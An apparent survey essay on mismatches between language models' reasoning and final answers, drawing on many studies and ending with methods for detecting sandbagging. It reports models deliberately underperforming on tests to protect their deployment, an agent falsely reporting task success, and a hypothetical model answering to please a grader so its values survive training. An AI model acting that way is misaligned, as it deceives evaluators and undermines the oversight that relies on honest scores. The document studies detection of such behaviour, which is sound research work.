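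One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. One of those incorrect replies argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection the model had not made when answering the first question.

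Each model answered every question in 4,834 such pairs ten times. The researchers counted a pair as post-hoc reasoning if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type, such as those comparing the lengths of two books, had to lean towards yes or no. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

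GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Models with a reasoning mode had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 0.04% (two pairs) with its reasoning mode on and a budget of 1,024 tokens. Raising the budget to 64,000 tokens increased the rate slightly. The model declined some questions for lack of information with the smaller budget, but with the larger one it wrote for longer and made up reasons for an answer.

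The contradictions could come from faulty recall. A change of wording can affect which facts a model recalls, as it does for GPT-5 when a question runs in the reverse direction. A model that recalls a wrong release date for a film in only one of the two conversations would contradict itself even if its written reasoning were faithful to what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the errors go in the same direction across a whole type of question, and that probes could partly detect this tendency before the reasoning began. A bias toward yes or no explains that pattern better than scattered recall errors would. A researcher could separate the two explanations by putting both release dates in the prompt, because a bias could still cause contradictions but faulty recall could not.

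### Right reasoning, wrong answer

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) examines cases where, unlike in post-hoc reasoning, a model's steps don't match its answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C when asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user replied, "Are you sure?", the model reasoned through the question again and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

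Every question in the experiment started a nine-round conversation. After the first answer, the user raised eight objections in random order, without offering new evidence. In some the user expressed doubt or disappointment, in others the user said that an expert or most people disagreed, and in two the user suggested a particular wrong answer. In each round, a language model read the reasoning, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and identified the option that the reasoning led to. This gives four possible results.

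| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning concludes on the right answer** | Both right | The model gives way although its reasoning doesn't |
| **Reasoning concludes on a wrong answer** | Right in spite of the reasoning | Both wrong |

The researchers then looked at the first round in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong. On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was still right at that point in 50.7% of cases with reasoning mode on and 12.8% with it off. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers.

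The counts behind those percentages support a more modest conclusion.

| Out of 700 questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer turned wrong | 67 | 179 |
| The reasoning was still right at that point | 34 | 23 |
| The reasoning was wrong or reached no clear conclusion | 33 | 156 |

Cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer rose from 23 to 34, or from about 3 to 5 per 100 questions asked. Other failures fell from 156 to 33. Because reasoning prevented most of these other failures, cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer would have risen to 41% of all failures even if their number had stayed at 23. The paper also reports that answers turned wrong at rates of 12.0% and 30.1%, without stating what these are percentages of. If the base is questions the model first answered correctly, right reasoning with a wrong answer occurred on about 6 and 4 per 100 of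 those, respectively.

The rise from 23 to 34 could be due to chance. If no question is in both groups, McNemar's test gives (34 − 23)² / (34 + 23) ≈ 2.1, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The result would exceed that threshold only if at least 13 questions were in both groups.

With reasoning off, the judge also has only whatever explanation the model includes in its reply, and an explanation defending the answer "D" is unlikely to conclude that the answer is C. A low figure is therefore almost guaranteed. Gemma 4 31B offers a better comparison, because Li and colleagues turned off its reasoning mode but had it reason step by step in the reply. Its reasoning was still right in 4 of 21 first wrong answers, or 19%. For GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in a separate section, the figure was 12 of 14. This fits the researchers' view that a separate reasoning section makes it easier for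 the answer to depart from the reasoning, but the samples are tiny and the models differ in many other ways.

The type of question also matters. On grade-school arithmetic, the reasoning was still right in only 8 of 25 cases. Li and colleagues expected a lower figure there because the answer to a calculation is its last line.

### What happens at the answer itself

Li and colleagues next took 80 replies, from any round, in which correct reasoning had led to a wrong answer, and measured the probability of each answer letter just before the model wrote one. The correct letter was the most likely in 84% of the replies, and its average probability across all 80 was 0.82. That share was 86% when the text leading up to the letter was the model's own.

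This suggests that the model's conclusion had not changed, yet it then wrote a different letter. The researchers believe that something, most often the user's suggestion, overrides the reasoning late in the process, because the failures were concentrated in the rounds where the user proposed a particular wrong answer.

Chance could be part of the explanation. A model that picks its tokens partly at random will sometimes pick an unlikely letter, and a researcher who collects only wrong answers will include these errors. In replies where the reasoning and the answer were both right, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.96. If each of eight rounds carried a 4% risk of a wrong letter, the chance of at least one would be 28%, well above the 12% rate of wrong answers. The real risk is probably smaller, because common sampling settings favour the most likely token more heavily and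 the average can include many questions with almost no risk. Still, researchers have to rule out chance before they look for another cause.

A researcher can easily run the control on an open model by keeping the reasoning fixed, closing the thinking section and sampling the answer 20 times. The original reply was an accident if the wrong letter appears only once or twice. If it appears most of the time, something other than the steps is determining the answer, and the researcher can remove the user's suggestion from the conversation to test whether the suggestion was the cause.

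### Scanning transcripts for a mismatch

The judge used in this experiment could search a large collection of transcripts for answers that contradict their reasoning. It would not find post-hoc reasoning, because the explanation can agree with the answer, as it does in the 36 + 59 case. This kind of search also requires the full chain of thought, which most outsiders cannot see for the leading commercial models.

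The first judge seems to have been fairly reliable. GPT-4o, as a second judge, read 100 of the transcripts with right reasoning and a wrong answer, and named the same conclusion as the first judge in 86. It found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one. But both judges read at most 6,000 characters of the reasoning. If that limit cut off the end of a long chain, they could have missed a late switch to the option given as the final answer.

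When mismatches are rare, even a small error rate can make most of a scanner's alarms false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a mismatch. A scanner that catches 86% of them finds 17. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only about one in seven flagged transcripts contains a mismatch. Someone then has to read the flagged transcripts or run a second judge on them.

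A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer also doesn't show which is right. Li and colleagues tried an automatic repair in which the model wrote a new answer to match its reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected a wrong answer in 13% of those cases and made a correct answer wrong in 56%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Their explanation is that reasoning under pressure mentions the user's wrong option as well as the right one, so the new answer can give either. The repair would also do harm wherever the reasoning was wrong and the original answer was right. Reasoning that reaches the right conclusion is good evidence that the model can work out the answer, but a scanner without an answer key can't check whether the conclusion is right.

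### When training rewards a different answer

Some Claude models show a behaviour that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", which raises the question of whether a final answer reflects what a model has worked out or what training has rewarded. Anthropic discusses it in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as part of its assessment of the model's welfare. It also occurred in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the later model's card, the model tries to write one word or number but writes another. It notices the mistake, tries to correct it and makes it again, sometimes many times, in language that expresses confusion and distress. It usually recovers, but occasionally submits an empty answer.

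Errors in answer keys could produce this pattern. In much of its training, a model earns a reward when its final answer matches a key. Suppose a key lists 13 as the smallest prime factor of 91. Each time the model answers 13, training makes that answer more likely for that question, while thousands of other questions teach it to divide correctly. The model would then work out 7 in its steps and still answer 13 out of habit. It has not come to believe that 13 is correct, and its attempts to correct itself are better evidence of what it has worked out than its final answer is.

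A wrong answer key is only one possible cause of thrashing. Ordinary text can also create a strong habit, and a wrong number that has appeared several times in a transcript becomes more likely to appear again. A researcher could check whether thrashing is more common on questions with faulty keys, and whether it stops when the question is reworded so that the rewarded answer no longer fits. For example, the reworded question could ask for one more than the smallest divisor of 91. If the model confidently answers 8 but still thrashes on the original question, the cause is the habit attached to the original wording.

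A model could also give the rewarded answer on purpose. For example, during training it might work out one answer but expect the grader to reward another. It might then mention in its reasoning that a low score could lead training to change its values, and give the answer it expects the grader to reward.

In that case the final answer would be evidence of what the model thought would earn a reward, and the reasoning of what it thought was true. A tester who compared only the answer with the key would mark it correct and miss that the reasoning disagreed with it. Even a tester who noticed the mismatch would be much less certain of the motive. The model might be protecting its values, or it might be giving the answer most likely to score, as training usually encourages.

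A researcher can't tell from a single transcript whether a model switched answers to earn a reward or to protect its values, but could test this by varying what the model has to gain. If the model gives the answer it thinks is right when no grader is mentioned, and the expected answer when it will be scored, the reward explains the choice. If it switches only when it has reason to believe that its answer will change its future behaviour, protecting its values becomes the more likely explanation.

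## Why can a model know a procedure and still get the procedural answer wrong?

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, the steps can be wrong. A model that explains trial division correctly might still write that 91 ÷ 7 leaves a remainder of 1 and conclude that 91 is prime, even though it might have answered correctly without the steps. A model can also start from facts it made up, or give a final answer that contradicts the conclusion of its steps. But some failures happen even when the model has everything it needs.

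### Longer procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, on procedures that required no planning or recall. Each procedure started with two numbers, S1 and S2, and listed between 5 and 95 steps, such as S3 = S1 + S2 and S4 = S3 − S2. Each model was prompted to carry out every line, show the intermediate values and give the last value.

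On average, the first answer was right 63% of the time for procedures with 5 steps and 20% of the time for those with 95. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for six models, including GPT-OSS-120B and the largest model, Kimi K2.5.

Even a low error rate per step can cause a fall like this. If a model gets each step right with probability r, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability rⁿ.

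| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 95 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | less than 0.01% |
| 98.3% | 92% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% |

A model that gets 98.3% of its steps right knows how to do arithmetic, but four out of five of its 95-step answers are wrong. No row matches both measured averages because the 15 models differed so much. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models scored very low even on short procedures, while others did well on those but much worse on long ones.

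Arithmetic slips explain only part of the 43-point fall in accuracy from the shortest procedures to the longest. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by 24.6 points over the same range, which could account for more than half of the fall in accuracy. Models also stopped before the last step more often on longer procedures. GPT-OSS-120B often answered without showing the steps, so some of its answers were direct ones, unless it had worked through the steps in its separate reasoning section.

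The scoring also required answers to match to three decimal places, and repeated multiplication could produce numbers with more than 190 digits, so a model that rounded along the way would be marked wrong. Accuracy was 34.7 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Several models stayed accurate on addition and subtraction at every length, so they could evidently keep their place in a long list. Accuracy fell by 23.9 points when a step could use any of the previous seven values instead of only the latest one. This may be because models have trouble finding earlier results, but all the procedures with longer look-backs also mixed operations, which by itself lowered accuracy by 22 points.

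Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, and the strongest of those would probably do much better, but the same calculation applies to them with longer procedures. A researcher can check whether a wrong answer comes from a slip by correcting the first wrong line and letting the model continue from there. If the model finishes correctly, it knew the procedure, but if it repeats the same kind of mistake, it may have the operation itself wrong.

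### Abandoning a right answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then change it. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 60 competition mathematics problems. They varied the length of the reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model started to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they ended the reasoning and took its answer.

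The researchers then read 80 randomly chosen cases in which the DeepSeek model's answer had gone from right to wrong.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer | 54 |
| It tried another valid method and made a mistake | 16 |
| Its reasoning became repetitive and the answer changed without a clear reason | 10 |

In the paper's example of the first kind, the model had counted 220 arrangements by 4,000 tokens. It then began checking its work, wrote "I think I may have overcounted", and changed its answer to 198 by 8,000 tokens. The final answer alone would suggest that the model couldn't solve the problem.

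How often this happens is much less certain. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. With 60 problems, a fall of 0.9 points is about half of one problem, which is impossible if the model gave one answer per problem, as the paper describes. The counts of changed answers are also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues report 31 changes from right to wrong from 1,000 tokens onwards and 79 from 12,000 onwards, although the first range includes the second. Their claim that extra reasoning does more harm than good after about 7,000 tokens depends on these counts.

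On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the same model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a net loss of about five questions. By McNemar's test, this drop would be statistically significant only if no question had changed from wrong to right.

Adding "Wait" may cause some of the second-guessing, much as a user's "Are you sure?" does. The researchers therefore looked at 312 responses in which the DeepSeek model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without an added "Wait". Of these, 71% contained an explicit reconsideration, and those responses were less accurate than the rest. But hard problems lead to both more reconsideration and more errors, so this comparison can't show that reconsidering caused the errors.

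The model also may not have settled on 220 at 4,000 tokens, since Datta and colleagues found that forced answers to numeric problems are unstable. A researcher could check by sampling the answer repeatedly from that point. If the model answers 220 nearly every time, it had the solution and later abandoned it.

On hard mathematics, reasoning step by step still works better than answering directly. Even at 16,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model's accuracy was nearly twice what it was at 500. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the best reasoning length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest.

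### Tasks that may be better without steps

For some tasks, written steps may be the wrong method. For their 2024 paper *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for such tasks, starting from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one experiment, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They can often do this without being able to state the rules.

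Models also did worse on this task when they reasoned first, as they did when recognising faces and when learning labels that had exceptions. The largest drop was 36.3 points, between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The written steps may not account for the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways. On three other tasks where verbal thinking hurts people, reasoning left the models' scores unchanged or improved them, so its effect on people only roughly predicts its effect on models.

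There is less evidence about newer models. GPT-6 Astra solves most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles directly, so it can recognise many patterns without steps, but this doesn't show that steps would hurt. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a task where steps might hurt. Models had to judge whether definitions were correct, and some of the definitions had a small but important omission. For example, one correct definition described spare components that stay idle until a primary component fails. In the falsified version, they stay idle until a failure occurs, with no mention of the primary component.

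Every model missed the problem in 69 of the falsified definitions. Reasoning could make such errors more likely, because a model can fill in what is missing from a definition and then conclude that the definition makes sense. Sometimes a model's reasoning identified the omission, but the model still accepted the definition. The paper acknowledges that people would also find some of these omissions hard to spot, so the models may simply have been more lenient than the test required.

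### Explaining a method without using it

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models can explain procedures they can't reliably carry out. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 and calculated the difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, used the same two numbers as its example and concluded that 9.90 was larger.

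Zhang believes that the architecture of transformers makes a split between knowing a procedure and carrying it out unavoidable. On this account, attention, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, can only blend what is already there, so another part of the layer has to produce any new number. That part can't multiply exactly, so training fills it with memorised patterns. And since training rewards only predicting the next token, nothing makes a model's explanation of a method guide its calculations.

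The last point fits what Lindsey and colleagues found when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. But a network doesn't need to multiply exactly to answer correctly, because it only has to give the right token the highest score. GPT-6 Astra's success at competition mathematics without written steps is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on this kind of calculation. Zhang's analysis leaves out models that use tools or explicit reasoning. Even in the decimal example, a model compares the numbers correctly once it writes down the steps, so the example is better evidence of a poor direct answer than of an inability to use the method.

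### The Potemkin argument

Mancoridis and colleagues argue more generally that a few questions, such as asking for a definition, can test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write haiku with an extra syllable.

The paper represents each possible understanding of a concept as a function f, which marks every relevant definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct understanding is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f that a person might have,

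f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

For people, passing a keystone rules out every misunderstanding. A model might have misunderstandings that no person has, and it could pass the keystone despite some of them. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A correct definition is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

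The logic is sound, but definitions are probably not keystones even for people, since students memorise definitions they can't apply. The paper accepts that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula before concluding that they understand it. The researchers didn't give their tasks to a comparison group of people, and instead selected examples of mistakes they judged people would not make. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining and using a concept is peculiar to models.

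A stricter keystone, which also required correct judgments of several examples, only modestly improved the chance that a model would get ten further judgments right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

The headline 55% failure rate for judging examples is double the models' actual error rate, so a reader could easily think that they misjudged most of the examples. The rate is doubled because a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest will get half of its guesses right, so twice the error rate estimates how often it guessed. The 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples are not doubled, so they are not comparable with the 55%.

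In a second test, models answered questions about a concept and then graded their own answers. The paper reports a failure rate of 62% and calls it a lower bound because every disagreement between an answer and its grade reveals at least one mistake. But that reasoning only supports a lower bound of 31%, the share of cases in which the answer and grade disagreed, rather than double that share.

Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. In game theory, for example, a model might have to build a payoff table in which no number appears twice and exactly the requested number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A person who understood Pareto optimality might still need several attempts to build such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of its game theory constructions, but only 18% of those about psychological biases. When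 models had to say whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, their answers were graded against the majority view of three experts, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

Even so, GPT-4o's failure to write an ABAB verse needs an explanation, since writing one takes little more than finding words that rhyme. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such failures to the gap between knowing and doing in agents (models that carry out tasks). It concludes that the understanding models show in use is real but uneven.

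### Agents that know the rule

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with current models in *ICLWorld*. An agent had to complete a task on a computer or with a simulated two-armed robot while following an arbitrary rule, such as writing customer notifications in a particular letter case or loading coloured blocks into a box in a set order. Before acting, it answered a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't affect the task.

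In this part of the study, the agents learned the rules from videos. There were 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks, each with three versions of the rule. The results are for GPT-6 Astra.

| | Rule questions right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 97.3% | 57.7% |
| Robot | 98.0% | 19.6% |

Difficulty controlling the robot seems to explain most of Astra's failures. The agent sees the scene through cameras and moves each arm by choosing directions and distances. In one run, Astra correctly identified the order of the blocks and started with the right one, but the block didn't settle into place. Astra tried several times to pick it up again and then gave up. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and wrongly reported success in the other 24%.

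Stating the rule in words also made little difference. Astra completed 24% of the 50 robot tasks with written rules and 28% with videos. Some of the written rules, such as an instruction to open only the upper red drawer, left almost nothing to work out.

The computer results are harder to interpret. Astra completed 48.6% of the tasks with each of the first two versions of the rules and 75.7% with the third. The goals and starting situations were the same, so trouble with clicking and typing can't easily explain the difference. Some rules take more work to follow. In Minesweeper, choosing the safe cell with the lowest sum of neighbouring clues requires a calculation for every candidate, while the safe cell nearest the top left corner can be found at a glance. Other rules conflict with what a model would normally do. In the game 2048, models were much better at following rules to maximise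 the score or the merged tiles than at following one to keep the largest tile in a corner.

In the main experiment, only 27% of Astra's failed computer runs earned any credit for the part that depended on the rule. In the rest, Astra either applied the rule wrongly or never completed that part. So most of the failures didn't come from long tasks that went wrong after the agent had applied the rule, either.

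The rule questions may also have been too easy. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much weaker model, answered all of them correctly for the robot tasks but completed only 5.9% of the runs. Picking a rule from a list is easier than working out what that rule means for a new set of objects.

### Missing concept or failed execution?

A model that states a rule and then breaks it may have memorised the words without having the concept, or it may have the concept and fail to use it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that behaviour alone often can't show which is true, because a network contains many mechanisms that can work in parallel. A sound mechanism might not activate, might receive a garbled version of the problem, or might not have enough computation to finish, or a less reliable mechanism might determine the answer instead.

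In two experiments, researchers looked inside models to find out why this happens. The first involved a small model that had learned to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Earlier researchers had concluded from its mistakes that it had no accurate street map, but later work recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the mistakes to how the model kept track of the taxi's position. In the second, models failed almost completely at balancing brackets until researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms inside them, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. This change added no new information, so the models must already have had a working method.

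It can also be a mistake to infer understanding from a correct answer. Queloz and Beckmann cite a model that classified film reviews accurately by relying on actors' names, and often changed its classification when researchers changed the name. A model could likewise reproduce a correct definition from memorised text without having a concept it can use.

For models whose activations are out of reach, a researcher can separate the rule from its execution and test each alone.

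| Test | If the concept is missing | If execution is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the correct result for a new case, without producing it | Fails | Succeeds |
| Produce a result that the researcher has fully specified | Succeeds | Fails |
| Apply the same rule in a longer task | Already fails in the short one | Fails more often as the task gets longer |
| Repeat the task with different materials | Tends to make the same mistake | Makes different mistakes |

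For the block task, Astra would first say in its own words where each block in a new set should go, instead of choosing from a list of options. In a separate run, the researcher would give Astra the exact place for every block, so it would not have to apply the rule. Liu and colleagues ran a control with no rule, in which Astra completed 5.4% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. That result shows that Astra needed the rule, but not how well it would do if someone applied the rule for it.

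For the ABAB verse, the researcher could give GPT-4o a list of words to end the third line, or let it check its draft and try again. GPT-4o would probably succeed, because it had already recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. When GPT-4o generated examples and non-examples of concepts and later judged them, its judgments contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A model with a fixed but wrong concept would accept its own wrong examples, so GPT-4o's errors look more like unreliable use of a concept than consistent use of a wrong one.

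A model might also pass both halves of the test but fail a short, easy task that combines them. Neither a missing concept nor poor execution would explain this well, so the researcher would have to consider whether a competing habit is interfering or the model is failing on purpose.

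## Can the difference reveal a capability that a model is hiding?

Developers and governments test new models for dangerous abilities and use the scores to decide which safeguards the models need. A model may score below its real ability because the testers gave it a poor prompt or too little room to reason. It may also score low because it deliberately holds back, which is called sandbagging. A better prompt or more room to reason can raise the score in both cases, so a rise alone doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

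The early study *AI Sandbagging* found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when told to, while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. These password-locked models are useful in research because entering the password shows what the model can really do, a check that testers of a new commercial model don't have.

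### What written steps could reveal

Comparing direct and step-by-step answers is most likely to expose sandbagging if the model writes out its decision to underperform. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral Large grade-school maths problems and asked for its best performance. A developer's note among the files warned that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a correct answer could put its deployment at risk, and then it gave a wrong one.

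A model that is hiding a capability might be right more often when it answers directly, because it can't first write out reasoning about whether to underperform. This would stand out in maths, where written steps usually help. A wrong direct answer followed by a right step-by-step one is much weaker evidence of sandbagging, because failed recall or too little unwritten computation can explain it.

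A model that isn't hiding a capability also sometimes does worse when it answers step by step, because it makes a mistake along the way or abandons a right answer. To allow for this, a tester can ask the same questions with and without giving the model a reason to underperform.

| | Direct answers right | Procedural answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a high score | 70% | 90% |
| Penalty for a high score | 69% | 55% |

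Answering step by step raises accuracy by 20 points without the penalty but lowers it by 14 with the penalty. Ordinary mistakes would affect both conditions, so they can't easily explain the reversal. The text about a penalty might distract the model regardless of its content, so the other condition needs a note of the same length. For this note, Tice and colleagues used a warning that the model would not be deployed if it did badly.

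Most published tests of sandbagging change something else.

| Test | What changes | Direct against procedural? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | The wording | No |
| Formal and casual questions | How much the question looks like a test | No |
| Training on one correct demonstration | The network | No |
| Adding noise | The network | No |
| Replacing the reasoning | The content of the written steps | Partly |

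In the last of these, *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) replaced the written reasoning in 2,419 underperforming cases with clean reasoning and restored the right answer in 99.3% of them. The answers evidently depended on the steps. But the clean reasoning came from the same model's correct attempts, so it may simply have revealed the answer.

A tester can also vary only the penalty. *Propensities Please* (2026) had models answer data-analysis questions in a plain condition, and again after a note that a high score would lead to the removal of an ability. It counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly in the plain condition. A wrong answer after the note is therefore unlikely to come from a complete lack of ability, though it can still come from chance. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 50 right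 60% of the time. It would answer about 80 correctly in the plain condition. If it tried those 80 again under the same condition, it would get about 68 right, so 15% would go wrong without any sandbagging. Repeating the plain condition would measure this chance error rate.

### The case for consistency tests

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) proposed resetting a conversation and replaying it in different ways to look for inconsistencies. In *Same Question, Different Lies*, a 2026 workshop paper, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues applied this idea to sandbagging with a method they called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³.

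They argue that a model without an ability fails in the same way however a question is phrased. A capable model that pretends to lack the ability has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices may be inconsistent. They compare such a model to an employee who holds back to avoid extra work and can't keep up a consistent act from one task to the next.

C³ puts a question to the model in several paraphrases and turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For two replies with embeddings a and b, the distance is

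distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The simplest version of C³ averages the distances and treats a high average as a sign of sandbagging. The method needs no access to the network and no examples of sandbagging to learn from.

The weak point is the claim that ignorance looks the same across versions. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday may give a different date each time. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which covers 16 models and six benchmarks, found that answers that stay the same across contexts are more likely to be correct. If so, a model that lacks the answer and is hiding nothing will often look inconsistent. Even strong models contradict themselves on logically linked questions. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 frontier models and found cases where a model accepted "if A, then B" but rejected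 "if not B, then not A".

A question with four options shows how the argument can fail.

| Model | Two answers match | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know, and guesses | 25% | 25% |
| Has a fixed misconception | 100% | 0% |
| Knows, and picks a wrong option at random | 33% | 0% |
| Knows, and always gives the same wrong option | 100% | 0% |

The argument for C³ works if the honest model has a misconception and the pretender picks answers at random. But an honest model that guesses is even less consistent than that pretender, and a pretender that sticks to one wrong answer looks exactly like a model with a misconception.

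*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion paper by the same team, reports that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. According to a plain-language summary of *Same Question, Different Lies*, the method "reliably detected fake incompetence", but "reliably" seems too strong for a test that can miss a third of cases.

The companion paper also found a serious fault in a rival method, which uses classifiers trained to recognise lies from embeddings. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest replies came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote a reply. They could even "detect" a difference between two honest models. Another method, in which a trusted model rates how suspicious each reply looks, tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious,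 so it would penalise an honest model for being weak. Any test of sandbagging therefore needs a comparison with honest answers from the same model.

### Patterns of right and wrong answers

In the four-option example, the guesser gets a quarter of the questions right while the random pretender gets none. Forensic neuropsychologists have long used this difference to identify people who feign impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 such questions will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is below one in a thousand. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

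The method has not worked well on small language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested several that were instructed to underperform, and none scored significantly below chance in any of 12 conditions. Llama-3-8B instead chose option E or F for 58% of its answers, whatever the question. Since it wasn't avoiding the right answers, its score was no evidence that it knew them. The shift towards two options is itself a clue, because the model spread its answers almost evenly when answering honestly. But some honest models also favour one option, as the small Qwen3 model did with YES, so this clue also requires a comparison with the same model's honest answers.

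*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses the difficulty of each question to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. A test for such patterns, set to flag 10% of honest runs, flagged at least 90% of runs in which models underperformed only on certain questions or after a trigger, but only 35% of runs in which they underperformed throughout. A second check, which compared a model's score on 40 questions with its own earlier record, caught 84% of the runs with underperformance throughout. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all sandbagging runs. If an alarm from either check counts, the pair will also raise more false alarms than one check alone. The second check also requires an honest earlier record, which a new model may not have.

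### Formal and casual questions

A model that hides an ability only from testers has to recognise when it is being tested. In one experiment, a researcher rewrote each of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology in two open-ended versions, one like an exam question and one like a casual message from a user. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 200 questions in each version. The researcher then repeated the experiment but told the models to answer wrongly whenever a question looked like part of a capability test.

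With that instruction, accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. It is unclear from the write-up whether this means 50 percentage points or half, but either is far larger than the negligible difference between the versions without the instruction. GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual questions as it had when answering honestly. Labelling the casual questions as a test also cut accuracy by at least 50%, so the models were reacting to being tested, and the change in wording alone can't explain the drop.

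This experiment compares two wordings and doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. It shows only that the comparison can detect a behaviour the researcher had asked for. The accuracy figures also leave out questions the models refused to answer, and these may differ between the two versions.

Models sometimes underperform without being told to, and a misunderstanding can then be mistaken for a motive. OpenAI's o3 gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Some researchers suspect that it took this as a hint about what the user wanted. When they removed wording that might give this impression, without telling the model to do its best, the underperformance disappeared. Other researchers replied that o3 had also underperformed with several other prompts when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when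 the score had unrelated consequences. They conclude only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour, which seems right to me.

In either case o3 could do the arithmetic, so its score understated its ability. Knowing the reason helps predict when this will happen again. A clearer prompt would fix a misunderstanding, but a model that underperforms to protect its deployment might do so wherever it detects the same threat.

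### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute tested several detection methods against people who were trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to underperform. Each of the locked models had to score at least 10 points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, with a gap that was significant by McNemar's test. A second team then had to find the sandbagging models without knowing the password or how many of the models were locked.

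That team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
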